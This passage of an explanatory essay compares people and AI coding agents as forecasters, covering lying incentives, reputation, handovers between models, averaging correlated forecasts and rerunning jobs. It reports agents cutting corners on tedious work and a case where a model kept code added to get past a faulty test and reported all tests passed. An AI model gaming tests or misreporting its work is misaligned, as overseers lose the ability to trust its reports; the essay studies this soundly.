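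People often cut corners to save time for something else. An agent has no free time to protect, so this reason may not apply to it. Its apparent dislike of long, tedious tasks could still lead it to cut corners, as could its provider's wish to save computing. A lead can't easily tell from one poor piece of work which of these is the cause. She can at least raise the agent's effort setting, if there is one, and see whether the work improves.

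Reputation gives people a reason to be honest, which Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues deliberately left out of their experiment. They show how it would change the incentive to lie. When a poor project is worth $5, lying pays slightly more than honesty, but a reputational cost of only 26 cents per accepted lie would remove the advantage. They also describe an experiment by Tergiman and Villeval in which people with a reputation to protect told fewer detectable lies and relied more on deniable ones. Reputation may therefore make false reports both rarer and harder to catch.

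An agent in a new conversation may have no record that its last forecast was wrong or that the lead now trusts it less. Without that information, it can't try to protect its reputation, though training may already have taught it to be careful. One agent's forecasts may also come from several models, because some tools switch models partway through a task. Wu and colleagues tested such handovers by giving models a session in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. Frontier models passed 97% of these tasks when they started the work themselves, but 81% when they took it over. In one session, Claude Opus 5.5 kept a line of code that an earlier model had added to get past a faulty test, and reported that all tests passed. The lead might reasonably blame the agent for that report, but no single model was responsible for all of the work behind it.

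Remembering past forecasts doesn't guarantee better ones. The students in the planning studies had plenty of experience of late projects but seldom thought about it. Agents often have no record of their earlier results, but a lead can give them one. That may not be enough, since the older models that Barkan and colleagues tested stayed overconfident even when they could see their earlier results. The lead could also use the instruction that worked for people, asking the agent to say how its last ten clean-ups went and then explain how that record affects its forecast for this one.

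### Asking more than one forecaster

With people, an outsider's forecast can offset some of the insider's optimism. In the fifth planning study, observers predicting when somebody else would finish overestimated the time, unlike the people doing the work. They also made more use of relevant past experience. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, separate AI estimators were still far too optimistic. Both results were measured, but on different tasks and with different kinds of forecast.

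Several forecasts help only if their errors differ. If each of N estimators typically misses by σ points and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average of their forecasts typically misses by:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If each estimator typically misses by 20 points, the average of five estimates misses by about 9 points when their errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.8, it misses by about 18, so asking five times barely helps. Copies of one model have the same training, so their errors are probably highly correlated, though 0.8 is only an illustration. People's errors are also correlated, as the planning studies show, so five optimistic engineers would help less than they would if their errors were unrelated.

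Changing models may not solve the problem. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested came from different companies and still tended to make the same wrong forecasts. But shared errors are easier to correct than those of engineers, whom a lead would have to measure one by one. If every copy of an agent overestimates its chance of success on refactorings by 20 points, she can measure this once and correct all their forecasts, at least until the provider updates the model.

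### Running the same job again

The clearest advantage of studying agents is that a researcher can have them repeat the same task. A student writes a thesis only once, and if it is late, the forecast may have been biased or the student may have been unlucky. Buehler and colleagues could find the bias only by averaging over many people.

Suppose the coding agent gives a particular refactoring a 75% chance of success. A researcher can restore the original files and have 40 fresh copies attempt it. If 20 succeed, the true rate is probably between 35% and 65%, so the forecast was too high for this job. She can run the same test on the clean-up, which the agent would rather not do.

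Gill and Qiao had no such option, because each student worked only on the tasks they chose. In one pair of tasks, students who picked the easier task succeeded 52.6% of the time and those who picked the harder one succeeded 56.3%. In pilot sessions where students had no choice, the rates were 75.7% and 43.2%, so selection had hidden a gap of more than 30 points. Gill and Qiao therefore had to use a statistical model to estimate each student's chances on the rejected task, and their finding that every mistake was toward the harder task depends on that model.

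Repeating a job doesn't solve the problems of effort and scoring described earlier, and it requires a job that can restart from the same state. A researcher can restore a code repository, but she can't undo an email that a customer has already read.

### Testing people and agents together

Zhuang and colleagues gave people and models the same test of choice-supportive bias and found that people were more biased than many of the models. Researchers could make a similar comparison for feasibility reports using the project game of Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues, with people in some adviser roles and AI agents in others. Both groups would face the same payoffs, and researchers could measure how each group's honesty changed as a poor project became more valuable.

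A second version could replace the random projects with real software jobs. Each adviser would inspect one job, state its chance of success and do the work if the decision maker chose it. The researchers could measure preferences and agents' success rates as in the experiment proposed earlier. To measure people's success rates, they would need several engineers of similar skill to attempt each job once, so the estimate would be less precise. The researchers could pay the same for every job to test whether people and agents also favour work they like when they have nothing else to gain.
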